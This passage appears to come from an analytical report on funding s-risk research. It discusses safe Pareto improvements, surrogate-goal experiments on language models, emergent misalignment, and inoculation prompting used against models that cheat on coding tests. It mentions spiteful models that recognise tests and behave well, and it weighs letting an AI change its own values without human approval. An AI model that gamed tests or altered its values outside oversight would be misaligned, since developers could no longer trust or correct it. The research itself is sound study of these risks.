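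In the main example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. This can happen even though the assistants can read each other's code, because each may insist on its employer's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield.

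A renegotiation program computes the outcome if both sides followed their original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep their original strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that an agent can always switch to some program of this kind without expecting to do worse, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

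The agents might still propose different improvements. Both might prefer almost anything to a missed meeting but disagree about which slot to fall back on, so they would face a version of the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

The paper's main theorem solves part of it. Each program now specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The theorem shows that agents can always switch, without expecting to lose by it, to programs that give each of them at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. In the meeting example, each agent would then get at least 1 instead of 0. To show that agents will switch, the paper also assumes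 that an agent with nothing to lose prefers the program that leaves more room for agreement.

The offer is safe to make because the fallback gives the rival no more than it would get by conceding completely. The rival therefore gains nothing by provoking a conflict to reach the fallback.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad the conflict would be. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and an efficient deal could leave either of them with nothing. The theorem then guarantees each agent only 0, which is no help if a real war would give each of them 10. It does not guarantee them the 40 from a simulated war. But if a real war would leave each of them at −1,000, a guarantee of 0 is very valuable. The result is therefore most useful for conflicts worse than surrender, which would include an s-risk for any agent that cares about suffering. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that a stronger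 guarantee is impossible in general, because agents can have beliefs that lead them to agree on nothing better.

The proof depends on assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy. The 2026 agenda describes how far researchers have got with each.

| Assumption | Why it matters | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents commit simultaneously | An agent that commits first might influence what the other does | Unpublished work suggests that the core argument survives without it, but the details need checking |
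| Agents that refuse the SPI do not bargain harder against those that accept it | Otherwise, being willing to use an SPI could be costly | Researchers have raised objections that nobody has fully answered |
| Agents can verify how a rival would have acted in other circumstances | Otherwise, a rival could secretly raise its demands against SPI users | Open, though surrogate goals might require less verification |

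One objection is that agents that know little about each other might set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and then treat SPI users more harshly. Another is that the 2024 paper's algorithm has a flaw. It offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same type of program, however aggressively that counterpart bargains, so a rival has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

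### Shorter lists of assumptions

When researchers prove a result without one of its assumptions, it applies to more agents. The list of remaining assumptions is therefore a reasonable measure of progress, as long as researchers haven't replaced the dropped assumptions with equally demanding ones.

The work on verification is a good example. In the original scheme, each country must be able to confirm that the other's commission follows its altered instructions. This is difficult if the decision happens in someone's head, and it would be just as difficult with a neural network that nobody can interpret. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids the problem by using promises that outsiders can check afterwards from what the players did. In one version, called a token game, the players promise what they will do for each combination of choices, then write their choices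 on slips of paper.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players pay each other. In one example, a version of the game Chicken, each player wants to dare while the other swerves. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Normally the second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for them.

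| Choices on the slips | Payoffs in the ordinary game | Payoffs in the token game | What the players promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second player concedes and the first pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second player concedes and the first pays 5 |
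| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second player concedes and the first pays 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the ordinary payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to write "Dare" or "Swerve" as they had to actually dare or swerve. Neither ends up worse off than in the ordinary game, whatever they choose. Someone has to enforce the promises, though nobody has to inspect anyone's reasoning. The scheme also leaves a 5/12 chance of disaster when both players write "Dare", whereas the new instructions in the desert example remove the war altogether. This remaining chance is a serious drawback if the disaster would be an s-risk.

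The 2026 paper also proposes measuring progress more directly, by how often a method produces an SPI in randomly generated games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine. Token games with payments yielded SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Success rates rose by 11% to 53%, depending on the method, under the assumption that players also avoid options that are worse than some random mixture of others.

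These rates let researchers compare methods on the same scale, which is rare in this field. They don't estimate how many real conflicts an SPI could improve, because the payoffs were random and real disputes have more structure. A method that finds more SPIs may also make it harder for agents to agree on which one to use. Payments tended to have this effect, since each player could try to claim more of the gain.

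*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to comparing sets of rules that agents might play under, again without predicting which outcome the agents would reach.

Progress sometimes adds to the list of open problems. Oesterheld has pointed out that proving everyone prefers an SPI to the default does not show that they prefer it to every other option, which the agenda calls a "justification gap". For instance, Bob might do even better with an agent that never gives in to threats. This made the case for SPIs look weaker, but researchers also learned what they still had to prove. The 2024 theorem was partly an attempt to close the gap by starting from any strategy an agent might have, not only from a default.

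### Robustness, and what could go wrong

DiGiovanni calls SPIs "unusually robust" because they avoid two common problems with attempts to reduce conflict. Agents don't have to agree on what a fair division would be, which even very capable AI systems might fail to do. Each side also makes the same demands as before, so the SPI itself doesn't make conflict more likely or anyone easier to exploit. This is a good argument for outcome robustness but a weaker one for implementation robustness, because promoting SPIs could have effects that the SPIs themselves would not.

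If SPIs are good for everyone, however, capable AI systems may well adopt them without help. DiGiovanni agrees this is likely, but worries that early AI systems or their overseers could rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it cannot consult humans, and expects this exception to add very little risk of misalignment. Developers may still hesitate, because the exception would let an AI system judge for itself when it may change its values.

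Timing also matters, because surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal dislikes having threats against that goal carried out, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate, but an agent that sets its demands first, knowing that threats will target its successor's surrogate goal, has much less reason to do so. If so, people can't leave the whole subject to future AI assistants, although the agenda's plan is to leave them some of the less urgent questions.

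The value of the work depends heavily on how likely such mistakes are, which the agenda does not estimate. If AI systems would adopt SPIs in 99% of cases anyway, even a perfect intervention could help only in the remaining 1%.

Promoting SPIs could also backfire. For example, advice to keep options open might cause AI systems to wait too long to make commitments that would support an SPI (*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, EA Forum version). An AI system that expects others to use SPIs might also raise its demands and then meet one that refuses, which is the outcome worth only 30 in the worked example. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to focus on clear mistakes in models' reasoning and avoid changing how they bargain in general.

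### Testing the ideas on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person whom a language model represents. Each scenario has two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with a threat to burn the same amount of money instead. If the surrogate goal works, the model gives in to both threats equally often.

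The simplest method was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model to respond to both kinds of threat the same way. A third used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The model answering the last prompt did not know that the real threat was harmless, so this could not affect its decision. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model for the rewriting step.

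A further 1,216 scenarios tested for side effects. In these, a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, so a surrogate goal should not change the model's behaviour.

| Method | Match between responses to the two kinds of threat | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
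| Separate prompts | Close second | 1–5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |

The separate prompts were therefore the best compromise, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that it gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to give in to pointless threats. This problem is more basic because a model that gives in to such threats can be exploited even without a surrogate goal.

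These results show that developers can make a language model treat two threats almost alike, as the theory assumes. The experiment did not test whether surrogate goals deflect threats, because no threatener had to decide whether to switch threats. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and they could only give in or refuse. If a target can also fight back, for example with adverts of its own, it is much less clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a better test of whether the method is safe for both sides.

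The Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing for the opposite problem, commitments that would rule out SPIs. At a workshop in February 2026, outside participants urged it to look for unambiguously bad behaviour in models. The planned tests check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand SPIs even when given an explanation, or fail to gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for what counts as unambiguously bad.

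By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make such commitments. The work is still a search for clear examples of failure. A few examples can prove that a failure is possible and may persuade developers to take it seriously, but they cannot show how common it is. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well the evidence will transfer to later systems. If the tests are uninformative, the center plans to put more effort into theory and preparing for AI-assisted research.

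It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The tasks include spotting where a document confuses two concepts, telling serious objections from superficial ones, and finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims. Some tasks involve reproducing results that the charity has not published, which makes it less likely that the model has memorised the answer. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, even with plenty of context, though this is an impression from using them, not a measurement. The charity plans to keep the benchmark private for now because AI companies could use it as a training target and so improve conceptual reasoning in general.

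## What counts as progress for the field and its organisations

Donors ultimately want to know whether an s-risk has become less likely. Dropping an assumption from a proof is a kind of progress, but several stages separate it from a reduction in risk, and the later stages are harder to observe.

| Level | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Papers, courses, fellowships | Count them |
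| Results that survive replication | Other teams find the same effect in other models | Read the follow-up work |
| Adoption | A developer changes how it trains its models | Rely on the developer's word, or inspect its training |
| Reduced risk | An s-risk becomes less likely | Nobody can |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026. They range from a paper in *Nature* to blog posts about moral philosophy, so the total is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned. The Center for Reducing Suffering also described its 2026 aims mostly as outputs, such as running a fellowship, publishing a book by Magnus Vinding and trying out video. Donors can easily check whether these things happened, but they would have to ask the book's readers whether it changed their priorities.

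Emergent misalignment has clearly reached the second level, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others have built on the original experiment. Inoculation prompting has reached it with qualifications, because other teams have reproduced both its main effect and its main weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that puts an invented word into the training prompts. On questions unlike the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.17 with an ordinary prompt and 0.37 with a prompt about quarantine, which models had treated as a synonym for the invented word. Maxime Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and several colleagues have since proposed a fix that trains the model on clearly safe examples under varied, ordinary prompts. According to CLR, this reduces the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data. Outside teams should test that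 claim.

Nobody can observe the fourth level, even in hindsight. In the earlier made-up estimate, a research programme lowered the probability of a catastrophe from 1.5% to 1.485%. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe would be 98.515% with the programme and 98.5% without it, so avoiding it would give people almost no evidence that the programme had worked.

### Two theories of how research helps

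In the 2024 measurement agenda, Taylor borrows Allan Dafoe's distinction between valuing research for answering a specific question (the product model) and valuing it for improving the research community (the field-building model). Under the product model, CLR's work might produce definitions precise enough for outsiders to use, tests for later AI systems, or evidence about which training choices make models spiteful. Under the field-building model, people who have learned to define a property, design a test for it and run experiments will be better placed to use opportunities that nobody can foresee.

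Taylor was more optimistic about field-building and thought CLR was "pretty likely" to make a major change of direction within a few years. The agenda therefore recommends spending little time on tasks that teach few of these skills, such as finding the best prompt for a current model.

A research product can visibly fail, as when a test doesn't predict anything or nobody uses a definition. It is much harder to show that field-building has failed, because even a failed experiment trains the person who ran it. Its supporters should say in advance what would count as failure. One sign would be that most of the people CLR trains stop working on anything relevant to s-risks. Another would be that the trained researchers respond no faster than newcomers when an opportunity arises, such as a developer asking for a test of spite.

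The evidence so far is thin. Taylor became research director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025 and left that August. Daniel Tan joined the staff from the summer fellowship and was first author of CLR's paper on inoculation prompting. But he has been on sabbatical with another organisation's alignment team since May 2026, and CLR says this may become permanent. Departures like these are not necessarily failures, because a researcher who understands s-risks may have more influence elsewhere. If the new work is unrelated to s-risks, though, CLR's achievement is to have trained an alignment researcher.

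More encouragingly, CLR took eight summer fellows in 2026, up from four in 2025, and its staff led three projects with 15 participants in SPAR, a mentoring programme. But these are enrolment figures, so they belong to the first level. CLR could learn more by comparing its former fellows, several years later, with applicants it narrowly rejected. This would help show what the fellowship added, since many applicants would probably have gone into AI safety anyway.

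### The Center on Long-Term Risk against its own plans

CLR has published enough about its intentions for outsiders to check some of them.

| Aim | What CLR later reported |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025, build a reputation as a leader in one relevant research area | Work on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, with follow-up by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Hire three researchers in 2025 | One named hire |
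| Run the fifth summer fellowship | Done, with four fellows |
| Run another Foundations Course in 2025 | Finished the first one |
| Add one to three empirical researchers in 2026 | By summer, one person had joined and another was on sabbatical |
| Turn its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) into practical requests to AI companies in 2026 | Published a new research agenda after outside criticism of its proposals |

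The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) largely achieved the first aim, although it never said how it would measure a reputation. It also shares the credit, since it describes its part in the original emergent misalignment paper as a collaboration. CLR fell well short on hiring, and two missing hires make a large difference to what a charity with six researchers can do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2025 review, posted that December, was also an appeal for $400,000, so it is likely to emphasise successes. It does acknowledge that staff departures significantly affected community building. The summer 2026 update doesn't report on two other planned hires, a community coordinator and a researcher to study when interventions are safe to carry out.

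CLR's change of plan on SPIs is easier to defend than its missed hires. It changed course on the advice of outside experts at its February workshop. If CLR had pressed ahead with its requests to companies, it would have met more of its plan but probably had worse results.

### From spite to malevolent personas

CLR's empirical focus has moved several times. In 2023 it published its analysis of spite, and in 2024 it published an agenda for measuring dangerous properties, which it now marks as superseded on its website. In 2025 it turned to model personas in general, and by mid-2026 it had decided to concentrate on malevolent ones. These changes could be a sensible response to new evidence or a drift towards work that is easy to publish.

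The explanation given by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) supports the first reading. It points out that nobody has access to the AI systems it worries about and that no single path to catastrophe looks especially likely, which makes it hard to plan backwards from the goal. It therefore wants findings that would be useful in many scenarios. In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), CLR's Niels Warncke, Riché and Tan argue that personas seem an "especially tractable" way to steer how models generalise, and that preventing malicious ones probably reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. The discovery of emergent misalignment also let researchers produce a broadly malicious disposition on demand and study it.

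There is also evidence of drift. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said in its 2025 plan that it wanted an "externally legible" agenda, and it chose among three candidates partly on the basis of opportunities for outside collaboration. One candidate it did not choose was how models behave in long interactions with each other, which is closer to the conflicts CLR has traditionally worried about. In the first half of 2026, its persona publications were mainly about how to teach a model some traits without others. The experiments on whether competitive games produce spite, which bear much more directly on s-risks, remained unpublished.

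Publishable work may also be crowding out important work. Six of the eight fellows in 2026 are studying personas and only one is studying SPIs, even though CLR says a lack of people is holding back the SPI agenda. The split may reflect who applied and who could supervise them. Experiments on language models suit a summer project, while bargaining theory takes longer to learn and has fewer teachers. CLR has tried to correct the imbalance with a four-week course on SPIs in August 2026, which also helps it find people to hire.

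Counting publications could miss valuable work that organisations keep private. The Center on Long-Term Risk keeps private much of its research on when interventions might backfire, and that research could be worth more than several papers if it stops one harmful project. But outsiders can't judge work they can't read, and any organisation could claim that its best work is secret.

CLR's record looks like a mixture of learning and drift. It had good reasons to study personas, but it hasn't identified a measurement result that led it to abandon the previous agenda. Its recent narrowing to malevolence suggests it noticed that its work had become too general. If CLR is learning from evidence, its promised new agenda should explain what the spite experiments found, even if they found nothing, and which results would persuade it to drop malevolent personas too.

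### Inoculation prompting at Anthropic

The clearest case of adoption so far is Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting. Two papers with that title appeared in October 2025. Tan and colleagues wrote one, mostly at CLR, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wrote the other through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on models learning to cheat on coding tests, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agree with users' mistakes or write abusive replies. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, though sometimes unreliably. For example, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was.

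Inoculation also worked in Anthropic's production training environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic says it already uses the technique when training Claude, to stop undetected cheating from developing into more dangerous behaviour. Outsiders cannot see how much difference the technique makes to the finished models.

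CLR deserves only part of the credit. In their blog post, Wichers and colleagues say that Tan's group studied the method concurrently and proposed its name. They also cite a third group that used it during reinforcement learning. Because several groups were converging on the idea, Anthropic would probably have had it soon without CLR. If the technique stays useful for 24 months before something better replaces it, and CLR's work brought its adoption forward by one month, CLR would deserve credit for about 1/24 of the benefit, or 4%.

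This calculation may be too harsh, because the two papers tested different things. Wichers and colleagues mostly measured whether a model learned the bad behaviour in its training data. Tan and colleagues targeted emergent misalignment, which is much closer to how Anthropic says it uses the method. Earlier work by Taylor and others on reward hacking had also given developers a reason to want such a safeguard. CLR's largest contribution may therefore have been helping to establish the problem, though others contributed to that as well.

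The link to s-risks is weaker. Inoculation might prevent a malicious persona from forming by accident, which would matter if the persona survived in a very powerful system. But Anthropic adopted the method to deal with cheating, and nobody has shown that it prevents spite or sadism. Wichers and colleagues also note that developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

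The case does show that research from a very small organisation can reach a leading developer. The earlier made-up estimate put the chance that developers would adopt a programme's results at 10%. That looks too low for a remedy as simple as adding a sentence to training data, especially if it solves a problem developers already have. It may be too high for surrogate goals, which would complicate an AI system to prevent a kind of threat that no customer has yet faced.

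### Uptake outside the field

If s-risk research is influencing AI safety more widely, its subjects should start to appear in other people's priorities, and some do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the conclusions of a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. Its priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together and monitoring of groups of agents after release. A companion report makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing AI agents and describes multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

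This is good news for cooperative AI, but the reasons given in the summary mostly concern present dangers. It includes monitoring as a way to detect coordinated misuse such as cyberattacks, and lists the adversarial tests among measures to make agents reliable enough for businesses to use. Tools built for these purposes might also help researchers study threats and bargaining between AI systems. They could just as easily be no help with that, because a group of agents can be stable and secure and still contain one that makes terrible threats. It is also unclear whether s-risk researchers deserve the credit, since companies were releasing many more agents and would have needed such tools anyway.

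Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, can also show signs that developers are using s-risk research. One Anthropic card has separate headings for a model's character traits and for concerning behaviour that the model initiates. Malice could come under either, but a developer could report only warmth and curiosity under the first. A more convincing sign would be a separate result for spite or cruelty, from a test that distinguishes them from ordinary harmfulness.

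Funders' decisions also provide some evidence. The *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. General support doesn't show which part of CLR's work a funder values. The grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute for research on spite are more informative, because those funders chose to pay for work on a specific malicious trait.

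## How to divide research effort under these doubts

Funders have to choose among at least five kinds of research while these doubts remain, and each kind is more vulnerable to some objections than to others.

| Line of work | Objection it deals with best | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Unmeasurable: tests produce numbers that other teams can check | Whether the results hold for far more capable systems |
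| Bargaining theory | Too far from real systems: a proof covers any agent that meets its assumptions, however capable | Whether real AI systems will meet them |
| Strategy research on when to intervene | Too speculative: researchers look for ways a project could backfire before anyone carries it out | Whether they have found the important ones |
| Training researchers | Too speculative: people can change direction as they learn more | Whether they stay in the field and find something useful to do |
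| Broad measures, such as better institutions or wider moral concern | Too speculative: they may help in scenarios that nobody has thought of | Whether they reduce s-risks at all, and how much one more donor adds |

Strategy research and training don't reduce risk by themselves, so a funder who pays only for them is relying on others to do the technical or political work later.

### Targeted technical work

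The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now has two research streams: experiments on model personas and theory about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The main reason for such targeted work, given by DiGiovanni, is that it changes only a few things, which researchers can understand fairly well, so it is less likely to backfire. It may also be easier than alignment, because steering AI systems away from a few terrible dispositions could take much less precision than giving them the right goals.

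He adds that the problems must be hard or obscure enough that others wouldn't solve them anyway. In an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, Riché and several co-authors suggest a problem that may qualify. During reinforcement learning, a model tries out different actions and, they argue, different motives for taking them. Developers have strong reasons to influence the actions, because these determine how well the model performs, but probably weaker reasons to influence the motives.

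The main drawback is that a targeted project depends on a particular story about how an s-risk would happen. If the story has five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is only 17% likely. The story can also be wrong because of something nobody has thought of, so people tend to overestimate how much good targeted projects do.

Technical work also involves a trade-off between ambition and tractability. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (Chi, 2024) describes three ways to make AI systems wiser, mainly in the sense of being better at careful moral reflection. Developers could prepare them to reason about difficult philosophical questions in general, improve their reasoning about a few dangerous topics, or steer them directly towards particular views. Chi expects general preparation to do the most good if it works and direct steering to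 be technically the easiest. Funders who always choose the projects most likely to succeed may therefore fund the least valuable ones.

### Broad measures and common-ground proxies

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding have argued for working on factors that contribute to many s-risks at once, and Ajantaival builds on their arguments. Baumann compares these factors to poor diet and lack of exercise, which are not diseases, but which a doctor can advise against without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Polarisation, narrow moral concern and vengefulness among powerful people might similarly contribute to many s-risks. Vinding's "bounding" approach is to keep a safe distance from the worst outcomes without first working out exactly where the danger begins.

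Ajantaival recommends turning these risk factors into positive goals, which he calls common-ground proxies. A proxy is something people can influence and observe that stands in for a goal they can't observe. These proxies are "common ground" because people who have never heard of s-risks may want them too. They include cooperative norms for new technologies, concern for more kinds of sentient being, and better reasoning in institutions. He expects them to attract more allies and make progress easier to measure. They should also be more motivating, since people who succeed in preventing something may have nothing to show for it.

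He thinks that risk factors compound, so the worst s-risks are most likely when several coincide, and concludes that it is better to keep many factors at fairly safe levels than to eliminate one. But this doesn't follow from compounding alone. Suppose polarisation and vengefulness are both at 8 on some scale, and the risk is proportional to their product, 64. Taking four points off one factor lowers the product to 32, while taking two points off each lowers it only to 36. Spreading the effort is better if each factor becomes harder to reduce as it falls. For example, if the same effort could take only three points off one factor or two off both, the products would be 40 and 36. The advice therefore depends partly on how much effort each reduction takes, which nobody seems to have estimated.

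A more serious problem is that a proxy can improve while s-risks get worse. DiGiovanni's example is wider moral concern. People who value the lives of more kinds of being may create more of those beings, some of whom will suffer. Wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because the AI system's mistake would affect more kinds of mind. Vinding replies to such worries that people in games, business and politics often can't foresee outcomes but still know which strategies are sound. But they have usually learned this from many earlier games, ventures and elections, and nobody has comparable experience with s-risks.

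Popular proxies may also be crowded. If the world already spends £1 billion a year on reducing polarisation, an extra £1 million adds 0.1%. The same sum would increase the combined spending of CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation by about 25%. On tractability and neglectedness alone, the polarisation project would be justified only if doubling spending on polarisation removed about 250 times as much s-risk as doubling the two organisations' spending.

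Broad measures look best if people will be able to change the course of the future for a long time to come. DiGiovanni recommends work on institutions particularly if conditions that lead to s-risks are unlikely to become permanent soon, or if nobody can stop them from becoming permanent.

### A share of alignment researchers' time

Lukas Gloor would like some alignment researchers to spend part of their time on s-risks. Many of the most promising interventions concern how developers design and train AI systems, which alignment researchers understand better than most s-risk specialists do. He is mainly speaking to alignment researchers who already think about how the future might unfold and how their own work could affect it.

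Even a small share would be a lot of labour by this field's standards. If around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, 2% of their time equals 20 full-time researchers, more than three times as many as CLR has.

Gloor also thinks this would help with the worry that alignment work increases some s-risks. He expects alignment work to affect s-risks, for better or worse, less than the best targeted measures do. People who care about the long-term future could therefore support a package that advances alignment and reduces s-risks overall. The package works only if the targeted measures do more good than harm.

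However, spare time may not add up in this way. If a thousand people each gave a week a year, they could all form first impressions of a problem without anyone finishing a proof. They would also be taking that week from work they consider more important. Part-time help seems most useful for short tasks that need these people's expertise, such as reviewing an experiment on spite or warning that a new training method is likely to reward spite.

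### Waiting and building capacity

Other people might do better to prepare now and act later. They can train researchers, save money, study subjects such as game theory and machine learning, and write down what they know about risk factors. DiGiovanni points out that people closer to an s-risk will have more information than today's researchers but less time to prepare.

*Planning and Preparedness*, which describes work on advanced AI at the American research institute RAND, similarly concludes that people have to develop the tools and plans they would need in a crisis long before it begins. RAND's researchers are also looking for "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. Teaching game theory to s-risk researchers comes close to being such an investment, because they could use it in other work. A stockpile of unpublished ideas about surrogate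 goals has fewer other uses.

An organisation that builds capacity risks preparing forever, because there will always be more to learn and the people it trains can go on to train others. The value of capacity also depends on how people use it. A course in machine learning may produce a researcher who prevents spite in AI systems or one who makes dangerous systems more capable, so funders need some reason to expect the better result.

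### Leaving for work with measurable results

Someone who finds all this unconvincing could fund malaria nets or improve conditions on farms instead. One argument for doing so comes from *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page. Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé develop two versions of bracketing. In one, the decision-maker ignores every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides by the effects on everyone else. In the other, the decision-maker looks for the largest groups for which it is clear which option is better overall. The four argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future.

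The main difficulty with bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person with such preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural way of applying bracketing over time avoids this loss.

Donors who insist on measurable progress would never fund work to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe, including human extinction. Leaving s-risk work is reasonable for donors who accept the unawareness argument or give little weight to the distant future. It is less reasonable for donors who think some s-risk projects do more good than harm and object only that the benefit is hard to see.

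### Strategic readiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses the term "strategic readiness" for understanding when and how interventions would robustly reduce s-risks. This includes working out in advance which developments would be reasons to act and which would be reasons not to. In early 2025, CLR intended to do this by applying near-term forecasts of AI progress to its threat models, planning for different scenarios, and modelling the effects of its interventions in them. By December, it wanted to identify conditions under which people could safely apply its work on personas and SPIs, and to watch for signs that those conditions had arrived.

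The argument for planning this way is that few interventions are good in every future. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses Matthijs Maas's term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate, such as whether humans stay in control of advanced AI. Chi thinks making AI systems wiser matters most if humans stay in control, and isn't sure whether it would help or harm otherwise. Giving AI systems preferences that are easy to satisfy matters more if humans don't stay in control, because such systems may find it easier to cooperate with other intelligent beings. A researcher who becomes more confident that humans will stay in control should therefore shift some effort toward making AI systems wiser and away from making their preferences easy to satisfy.

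The conditions in the table are illustrative.

| Possible action | Would support acting | Would warn against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask developers to drop a competitive training method | Several teams find that it makes models of different sizes spiteful, and that the spite survives later training | The replacement produces models that never punish cheats and are easy to exploit |
| Ask developers to allow surrogate goals | In experiments, agents that make threats switch to the harmless target | Agents raise their demands when they expect rivals to use SPIs |
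| Publicise research on sadism | In surveys, people who read about it become more opposed to it | Some readers show more interest in imitating it |

People should write such conditions down before the evidence arrives, while they have less reason to explain it away. They also have to allow for delays. If a developer needs a year to change its training method, a warning six months before the dangerous model is finished comes too late. But earlier warnings are likely to rest on weaker evidence, and waiting for certainty may amount to deciding not to act.

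Readiness also doesn't overcome unawareness, because nobody can list a warning sign for a danger they haven't thought of. It is most useful for narrow interventions with a few known ways to go wrong. DiGiovanni mentions that AI safety work could go wrong in a way that is easy to miss, by making developers complacent and so increasing the danger. So before giving a developer a test for spite, researchers could ask what the developer would do differently if a model passed.

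### What a pilot study is worth

A small study can be worth doing if it prevents a large mistake. Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects. Project A would promote a new way for AI systems to bargain, and is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Project B would check reward functions for sign errors and would certainly do 2 units of good. With no further information, the funder should choose B.

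Suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether A would help. Half the time, the funder would learn that A would help, choose it and gain 10. Otherwise, the funder would choose B and gain 2. The expected result rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the test is worth up to 4 units.

Suppose instead that the test is right only 60% of the time, whether A is good or bad. If A passes, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, which is slightly better than B. If A fails, its expected value is −0.8, so the funder chooses B. The two results are equally likely, so the funder can expect 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.4. This test is worth 0.4 units, a tenth as much as the perfect one. If its accuracy were below about 56%, it would be worth nothing, because B would be the better choice even when A passed.

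| Test of project A | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No test | 2.0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 2.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 4.2 |
| Always right | 6.0 |
| Right 60% of the time, and every mistake passes a bad project | 2.0 |
| Right 60% of the time, and every mistake rejects a good project | 2.8 |
| Right 50% of the time, but the funder trusts it | 1.5 |

A test's usefulness depends on what kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many. A test that is right 60% of the time is worthless here if all its mistakes are false reassurance. Tests of spite could easily have this flaw if spiteful models recognise them and behave well. A test that the funder wrongly trusts is worse than no test, because it leads the funder to choose A half the time for no good reason.

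The value of a pilot study therefore depends on how valid its measures are. In this example, raising a test's accuracy from 60% to 80% adds 1.8 units, more than four times what the original test was worth. Running more tests of the same quality can also help. If five tests are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result is right 68% of the time. But if a model detects that all five are tests, they may all be wrong together.

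Information also has no value to a funder who would make the same choice whatever the result. CLR's planned tests of how models reason about SPIs could change what the charity does, at least on paper, because DiGiovanni has said what it would do instead if the tests prove uninformative.

### When to spread the money

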